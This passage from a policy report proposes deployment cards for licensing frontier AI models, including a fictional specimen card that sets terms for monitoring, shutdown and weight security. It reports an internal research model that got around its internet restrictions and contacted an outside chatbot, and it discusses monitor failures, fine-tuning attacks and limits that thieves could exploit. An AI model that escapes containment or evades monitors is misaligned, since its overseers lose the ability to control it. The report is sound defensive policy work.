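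The FRONTIER Act has the same threshold, although it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Officials could raise the figure but not lower it. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms when they set it, yet those improvements are a reason to lower it. The Secretary could use the bill's emergency orders only against models above the threshold, not against an equally dangerous model just below it.

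Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after, which is close to the EU's threshold. A regulator could keep lowering its computing threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless models.

Warner's bill omits the figure. It defines a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This definition describes the danger directly, but developers cannot know whether a model is covered until they have tested it, and lawyers could argue for months about what counts as "serious".

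A two-step rule would work better. Any company that had spent more than, say, $1 billion on AI development over three years would run a short, standard set of danger tests on every new general-purpose model, and the regulator would repeat some of them. Only models that exceeded a set score would need a card. The FRONTIER Act uses the same spending figure for its middle tier of developers. Because an efficient newcomer might spend much less, the same tests should also apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

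The computing threshold would still be useful before training, when there is no model to test. A company knows roughly how much computing it plans to use, so the regulator can require secure data centres before the weights exist.

### Requirements that no test can demonstrate

Testing cannot prove that a model meets some of the most important requirements. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety objective: the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people should be below one in ten million per year. To show this from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a regulator would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

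The FRONTIER Act raises a different problem because it requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests can provide some of the evidence, but someone still has to decide how many cured patients would justify a small chance of catastrophe.

A card can partly avoid the problem by limiting what the regulator has to prove. It may be impossible to show that 10,000 agents with open web access will never cause a disaster, but practical to show that 100 agents with three tools cannot move money or reach a power station's controls. The regulator could start with the smaller deployment. This approach works well for agents but less well for dangerous knowledge, because a single conversation might be enough to help someone make a weapon. In such cases the regulator has to judge on incomplete evidence, and the card should record this.

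*Certified Safe* argues that developing better evaluation techniques and starting work on the conditions for release cannot wait until Congress creates a regulator.

### Hidden use

A company could obtain a card for its public service and run a different model internally. Salvador recommends research on ways to track and detect large uses of computing. Congress could also place legal duties on the cloud companies that supply the computing power. California's failed SB 1047 would have done this, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

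Such tracking would be good at finding an unapproved training run that occupied a data centre for months, but it would often miss a few machines running an unapproved version of Model X, especially in the developer's own buildings. Finding those would again be a job for inspectors and whistleblowers.

### Staff and knowledge

AI companies can pay specialists far more than a government agency can, and they know their own models better than any outsider. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory government testing before release. Under the plan, the testing agency could not block a model, and developers could release their models if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force if the agency lacked the staff to finish its tests on time.

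The workload may be modest, because the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories. If each applies for six cards a year, and each application takes ten specialists four weeks, the applications would require 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 27 full-time specialists. If each laboratory also needs a partial retest every week, at two weeks of work per test, the regulator would need about 12 more. Inspectors, lawyers and managers might bring the total to about 100, which is small for a federal agency.

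These figures are illustrative, and the regulator would sometimes need more staff than the average. If all five laboratories applied in the same month, it would need 50 specialists at once. It could hire outside experts for busy periods, but many of the best candidates will have worked for one of the applicants. The institute suggests that with so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. The regulator could charge application fees to pay competitive salaries, as the FDA has done with drug companies since 1992.

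### Delay

If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, a 60-day wait takes up a third of the model's time on the market. Users also lose out, because the delayed model might have helped a doctor reach a diagnosis or a security team fix a flaw.

Drug regulation shows why deadlines matter and why they should not be too short. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in thousands of children abroad but only 17 known cases in the United States. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days.

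Much of the review of Model X could take place during training. The law would also have to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to overwhelm officials with documents, and automatic refusal would penalize developers for the regulator's delays. If the regulator can attach conditions to a permit, the law could instead let the developer offer conversations, but not agents, to a limited number of vetted customers after 45 days without a decision, until the regulator decides.

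### Influence of large companies

Large developers can shape a regulator by supplying its experts, proposing its tests and hiring its former officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, each would-be verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to the government's approval. Verifiers might compete for customers by proposing ones that suit developers. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, urged Senate leaders in September to have the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

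Large companies may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Spending thresholds reduce this problem, and requiring only the short danger tests for less capable models would also reduce it.

The regulator's place in government also matters. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split it, giving the safety work to the NRC and the rest to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Salvador would put the AI regulator inside that department, and the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. An independent agency would have fewer conflicts of interest but would take longer to set up. Wherever the regulator sits, it should publish its reasons for each card.

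### Foreign and open models

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, like a card, could not stop a developer abroad from publishing its weights. The order would bind only the American developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's answers, but a foreign laboratory that had copied Model X's abilities on its own could ignore it.

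The objection is strongest when a foreign model is as capable as the one the regulator wants to restrict, because the restriction then burdens American users and hardly slows an attacker. It is much weaker when the American model is well ahead, because a card that keeps a new ability from the public for six months gives defenders that time to prepare, even if a foreign developer eventually publishes a model with the same ability. The regulator should therefore compare Model X with freely available models at each review and relax any condition that no longer prevents much harm.

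### False reassurance

A hospital might see that Model X had a card and stop checking the model's answers. The regulator could reduce this danger by listing on the card what it did not test. If it had never tested the model on children's doses, it should warn hospitals of that in one plain sentence near the top.

Approval can also weaken victims' rights. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device barred a patient's state-law claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug label the FDA had approved. One important difference was that the device law had a clause overriding state requirements. A card law should therefore state that a card is not a defence to a lawsuit.

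Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would risk bankruptcy to assess a frontier model. But because verifiers would face so little liability, the regulator needs to be strict and prepared to revoke their licences.

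### What the alternatives can do that a card cannot

The main alternative to a card is to regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their rules would apply based on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research. Kaplan's figures strengthen their case, since a large developer remains large even if its next model needs little computing.

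Many dangers also arise before there is a product to approve. For example, a card for Model X would not show how far the developer had automated its own research. ARI would require quarterly disclosures on that subject and government examinations of the company. Rules for the company could also cover a prototype it never intends to release, such as the one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

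But company-level rules are poorly suited to controlling a single service. If a licence allowed the developer to operate as long as its general safety programme was sound, the regulator might have to threaten the whole business to stop one unsafe service. It could add terms for each model to the licence, but those terms would amount to deployment cards.

| Alternative | What it can do that a card cannot | What it leaves undone |
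|---|---|---|
| Audit | Find bad practices across the company that no condition mentions | An auditor usually reports a problem but cannot order a repair |
| Liability | Compensate victims, and give developers a reason to avoid harms nobody foresaw | It acts after the harm, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay |
| Safety case | Explain why an unusual design is safe enough, without a fixed checklist | It binds nobody unless a regulator turns its assumptions into conditions |
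| Company licence | Cover research, security and staff before a model exists | It does not set limits for each model and service |

Supporters of approval usually give liability too little weight. A regulator can write conditions only for dangers it has thought of, while a developer that must pay for any harm it carelessly causes has a reason to look for others. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop that would give the other duties their force. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because no court award could undo 1,000 deaths and few companies could pay for the damage.

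Congress could divide the requirements between a company licence and a card. The licence would cover security, internal research and protection for whistleblowers, and auditors would check compliance every year. The card would then need only the terms specific to Model X, which would make it shorter and quicker to amend.

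## What would a completed card look like?

The card below is an original illustration, and all names, dates and test results in it are fictional. No regulator has issued or reviewed it, and it assumes that Congress has created a regulator with the power to do so. A complete example is useful because terms that look sensible separately can conflict when one holder has to follow them all. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a similar example for company policies, written for an imaginary developer and drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice and partly from California's SB 53.

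### A public page and a confidential annex

Customers need to know the card's scope and warnings. A hospital needs to know that the regulator never tested Model X on children's doses, and a business that relies on the agents needs to know that they may stop within ten minutes. Neither needs to know which buildings hold the weights or how fast data can leave those buildings. A thief who knew that limit and the alarm settings could copy the weights slowly enough to avoid notice.

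Nuclear regulation divides its documents similarly. After NRC security orders, including three in 2003, reactor operators revised their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them in October 2004. The Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) mentions general results, such as more patrols, but the details remain protected information. Even so, the plans are binding, because the NRC's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires each operator to meet the security rules through NRC-approved plans, including one for cyber security.

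Secrecy could also hide weak terms, so the regulator should publish every term unless it can explain how an attacker would use it. A large data centre's role in serving Model X may be secret even though its location seldom is. The public page should give the annex's date and fingerprint so that nobody can replace the annex unnoticed.

### The public page

*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, by Brooks, Huang and Mace, proposes plain-language cards for policymakers. Its rewritten extract from Meta's card for Llama 3.1 is easier to follow, but it omits that the training data included about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and more than 25 million synthetic examples. This report's specimen card uses ordinary words but keeps the figures that readers can act on.

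Brooks and colleagues also show why warnings need to include figures. The card for one popular image model mentioned a filter that "strongly reduces the chance" of seeing harmful material from its training data, but left out the results of a check on 3,000 items, in which the filter correctly tagged only four of the 12 harmful ones.

The format borrows from the FAA, which reserves the first three notes on every aircraft data sheet for the same subjects. If an older aircraft has no flight manual, the data sheet must also give the exact wording and location of each required placard. The specimen likewise gives the exact wording and location of its warning.

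| Field | Text | Reason | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Model X, version 1.0. Weights file: 2 terabytes, fingerprint 4f9a…c27e (shortened here). Fallback: Model W, version 3.2. | Approval of one version should not cover another. | Aircraft data sheets, which list each variant |
| Holder | Model X Developer, Inc. | One company must answer for every condition. | Boeing's entry on the 747 data sheet |
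| Category | Public service with agents. | A model used only by trusted staff might need fewer tests for bias. | Aircraft categories, as adapted in *Certified Safe* |
| Users and channels | The public: conversations on the holder's website and app. Registered businesses: conversations and agents through a programming interface. Verified security organisations: the same, plus working demonstrations of attacks. The holder's staff: the same as registered businesses. | The holder can check an account more easily than a user's purpose. | Separate access to Mythos and Fable |
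| Functions | Conversations. At most 10,000 agents at once, which may read web pages, work on files that customers supply, and run code in a sealed environment. A person must approve any job longer than eight hours. | An inspector can test each limit. | California's driverless car permits |
| Exclusions | All unlisted uses, including publication of the weights. Agents may not log in to outside accounts, send messages or make payments. Hospitals and utilities must first show that they can work safely for 24 hours without Model X. Help with weapons of mass destruction: the model must refuse at least 99 per cent of the regulator's dangerous test requests and no more than 5 per cent of its harmless ones. | New products need permission, but one jailbreak is not a breach. | Salvador's ban on unlisted uses; China's paired refusal tests |
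| Warning | Above the first message: "Model X makes mistakes. In tests, 4 in 100 medical answers contained a serious error. The regulator did not test children's doses. We will tell you if a safety rule changes your answer." | Users need to know what the regulator did not test. | Boxed warnings on drug labels |
| Shutdown | Longest time to stop: one agent's job, 1 minute; one account, 5 minutes; all agents, 10 minutes; one function, 30 minutes; the whole model, 1 hour, including the move to Model W. | Customers need to plan for a stop. | Completion times in reactor specifications |
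| Monitoring | Software screens every conversation. Staff may read one only if two monitors flag it or it is part of a small random check. The monitors must find 94 per cent of harmful conversations that the regulator plants, and wrongly flag at most one harmless conversation in 100,000. The holder keeps ordinary conversations for 30 days. | With a detection rate alone, the holder could flag everything. | The EU Code's privacy-preserving logging |
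| Reports | The holder reports stolen weights, loss of control, or deception that defeats a monitor within 24 hours, even if nobody is hurt. A full account follows within 15 days. Anyone may report a problem to the regulator. | A harmless escape can reveal a weak safeguard. | The EU's Code and its Cyber Resilience Act |
| Changes | Minor corrections: notice within 24 hours. Fine-tuning or a looser filter: a partial retest before release. A new type of tool or a newly pretrained model: new approval. Weekly fine-tuning against jailbreaks may follow an agreed plan. | The effect of a change matters more than its size. | FAA change classes; FDA change plans |
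| Term | 1 July 2028 to 30 June 2030. After a timely renewal request, the card remains valid until the regulator decides. | The holder must show that old evidence still applies. | US federal licences |
| Appeal and correction | An independent panel reviews an emergency order within ten days, while the order stays in force. Fines and non-urgent revocations wait for the panel. The regulator answers requests to correct the card within 90 days. | Urgent orders need speed, and the rest can wait. | The FAA's 90-day limit for data sheet corrections |

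The entry for staff goes further than current company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, but only in some cases to internal use.

The 24-hour deadline has a precedent in European product law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, since 11 September 2026 makers of digital products have had 24 hours to give an early warning of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. The specimen also explicitly names loss of control. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that EU law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but may not cover similar future incidents.

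The regulator's public reporting channel follows the EU's Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the Code requires developers to let users and other outsiders report incidents, and to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for any they have missed.

### The confidential annex

| Field | Text | Reason | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Version and fingerprint of every filter, tool and system prompt. | Attackers could study the filters' exact versions to find ways round them. | The design data behind an aircraft's type certificate |
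| Sites | Northfield, Riverton and Eastlake, all at security level 3. The regulator decides on another certified site within five working days. If it raises the required level, sites below that level must stop serving Model X. | One poorly protected copy is enough for a theft. | Reactor security plans; RAND's levels |
| Access to weights | Two people must approve any access. At most 20 people may make full copies. | Nobody should be able to take the weights alone. | RAND's level 3 |
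| Outgoing data | Text answers: 160 megabits a second across all sites. Everything else: 25 kilobits a second. The holder closes the connection within 15 minutes of a serious mismatch. | A thief could use these figures to pace a theft. | RAND's limits on outgoing data |
| Shutdown triggers and authority | One job: use of a forbidden tool; monitoring software decides. One account: several agents attack outside systems; the software or the duty officer decides. All agents: agents in several accounts evade monitors; the software, the duty officer or the regulator decides. One function: the same fault in unrelated accounts. The whole model: widespread dangerous help that smaller measures fail to stop. For the last two, the duty officer or the regulator decides. | An attacker could stay just below a known trigger. | Automatic protection settings in reactors |
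| Flag review | Staff review each flag within 24 hours, and 100 randomly chosen flags a day that the second monitor dismissed. | An unread flag protects nobody. | Surveillance requirements for reactors |
| Monitor failure | One of the two agent monitors fails: repair it within four hours or start no new agent jobs. Both fail: stop all agents within ten minutes. The conversation monitors fail: stop conversations after one hour. | An attacker could strike while monitoring is down. | Limiting conditions for reactors |

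### A customer fine-tunes the model

Suppose a law firm wants to fine-tune Model X on 5,000 of its old letters so that new drafts match its style. The holder does the training, since the firm never receives the weights, and saves the result as an adapter file. The manifest doesn't list the adapter, so the data centre's software won't load it. The firm has to apply for a supplemental card and test the adapted model first.

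*Certified Safe* cites a covert attack that used fine-tuning to get past the protections on a company's own programming interface. Training examples in such an attack can look harmless, so checking the firm's letters would not be enough. *Certified Safe* also suggests that if customers can fine-tune a model, the safety tests should include fine-tuning. Model X's original tests did not include it, because the model's card does not offer fine-tuning to customers.

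Still, a change of writing style shouldn't require a full application. The card could allow the holder to make adapters for verified customers without a supplemental card, as long as the adapted model has no agents, it passes the refusal tests, and its safeguards withstand an attempt to remove them.

Under the specimen, a supplemental card covers only the versions of Model X it names, but the holder may update Model X every week, so the firm's permission could be out of date within seven days. The permission should carry over to each new version once the holder has repeated the tests with the adapter. The specimen also doesn't specify who reports harm from the adapted model. The holder should do this because it can see the traffic.

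### Demand requires a fourth site

The card's rules for adding a site work well. If use grows by half, to 150 million conversations a day, the holder may want to rent space at a fourth site, Westbrook, which already has a level 3 certificate. The holder must apply and keep the weights out of Westbrook until the regulator decides, which takes up to five working days. In the meantime, the holder can limit how often each customer uses the service.

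However, the extra computers could not send out all their answers, because the limit of 160 megabits a second applies to all sites combined and 150 million conversations would need about 240. If the regulator raised the limit to 240, the amount of data that could leave in 15 minutes would rise from 18 gigabytes to 27. To keep the possible loss at 18 gigabytes, the regulator would have to cut the time for closing the connection to ten minutes.

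The public page sets no maximum number of conversations, but the confidential data limit effectively does. Customers could plan for growth without knowing that the service cannot expand. The public page should therefore give the largest daily volume the regulator has approved. An attacker could use that number to estimate the data limit, but a company's own traffic announcements would reveal almost as much.

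Even without growth, the limit is too strict at busy times because it is based on average demand. If evening traffic were one and a half times the average, Model X would again need 240 megabits a second. Under the FAA order on notes, engine data sheets can give one temperature limit for five minutes of take-off and another for continuous running. Similarly, the annex could allow 240 megabits a second for eight hours a day and 120 for the other 16, which would leave the daily total unchanged.

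Neither part of the card binds the cloud company that owns Westbrook. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require both developers and the services that host and run models to secure the systems they control. Without such a law, the holder has to rely on its contract with the company.

### A new tool raises the model's hacking ability

If the holder wanted to add a hacking tool, the card would clearly require new approval. The harder case is a tool that someone else releases. Suppose an outside group publishes a free program that connects Model X's answers to hacking software on the user's computer. At approval, Model X completed 8 of the regulator's 50 hacking tasks. With the program, it completes 23, which is above the danger threshold of 20 in its certification basis.

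The holder has changed nothing, so the field on changes doesn't apply. The six-monthly capability tests should reveal the problem, but perhaps not for months, and the card requires no action until then. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework requires an update if new integrations raise a model's risk. The card could set a similar trigger with a deadline, such as a retest within seven days after the holder learns of a tool that might substantially increase a dangerous ability.

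Once the score passes 20, the regulator can reopen the approval and narrow the scope. For example, it could allow only verified security organisations to ask Model X to search for weaknesses in software. Defenders would keep the model's help, and other users could still ask about other subjects.

The security terms are too blunt for this case. A model with this ability might need level 4 protection, but all three sites are at level 3. If the regulator raised the required level, the holder would immediately have to close every site, ending 100 million conversations a day over a risk that comes mostly from one function. The regulator could instead give the holder, say, six months to move to level 4 sites. The delay carries some risk, because someone who stole the weights in that time could ignore any limits on users. That risk would be acceptable if freely available models were almost as good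 at hacking as Model X, but not if Model X were far ahead.

### The monitoring system fails for six hours

Suppose a faulty software update disables all of Model X's monitors at noon and engineers restore them at 6 p.m. The card requires all agents to stop by 12:10. By then they may have taken 600,000 unmonitored actions. Without the rule, they could have taken 21.6 million by 6 p.m.

The card should also require anyone who acknowledges an alert about Model X to check that the affected agents have stopped, and to stop them manually if they have not. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why. An internal research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes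 later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand for about another two and a half hours.

The rule for conversations is too strict. It requires them to stop at 1 p.m., and moving users to Model W wouldn't help because its monitors are down too. Over the next five hours, the holder would turn away about 21 million conversations. Under the earlier assumptions, about 21 of those would be seriously harmful, and working monitors would have caught about 20.

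A better rule would let conversations continue while the filters that block dangerous requests still work. The holder would save the unscreened conversations and check them within 24 hours of the repair. It would discover some abuse several hours late, but could still close the accounts responsible. If the filters failed as well, the one-hour limit would make sense.

After six hours, the holder would have 25 million conversations to check. To clear them in a day while screening new ones, it would need a quarter more monitoring capacity. If monitoring normally added 20 per cent to its computing costs, the extra capacity would add another 5 percentage points. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost of its monitoring instead of charging customers.

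The specimen also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a broken monitor can be mistaken for one that has found nothing to flag. Model X's first conversation monitor normally flags about 70 conversations a minute, nearly all of them by mistake, so even one minute without a flag would be suspicious. The card should require an automatic alarm when that happens.

Finally, the holder would not have to report the failure, because the 24-hour list covers only stolen weights, loss of control and deception by the model. The card should add any complete monitoring failure to that list. Engineers should also copy the records before they repair the system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a similar rule for high-risk AI systems in Europe. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings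 about the cause. For Model X, repairs should be able to begin once the holder has notified the regulator and copied the records.
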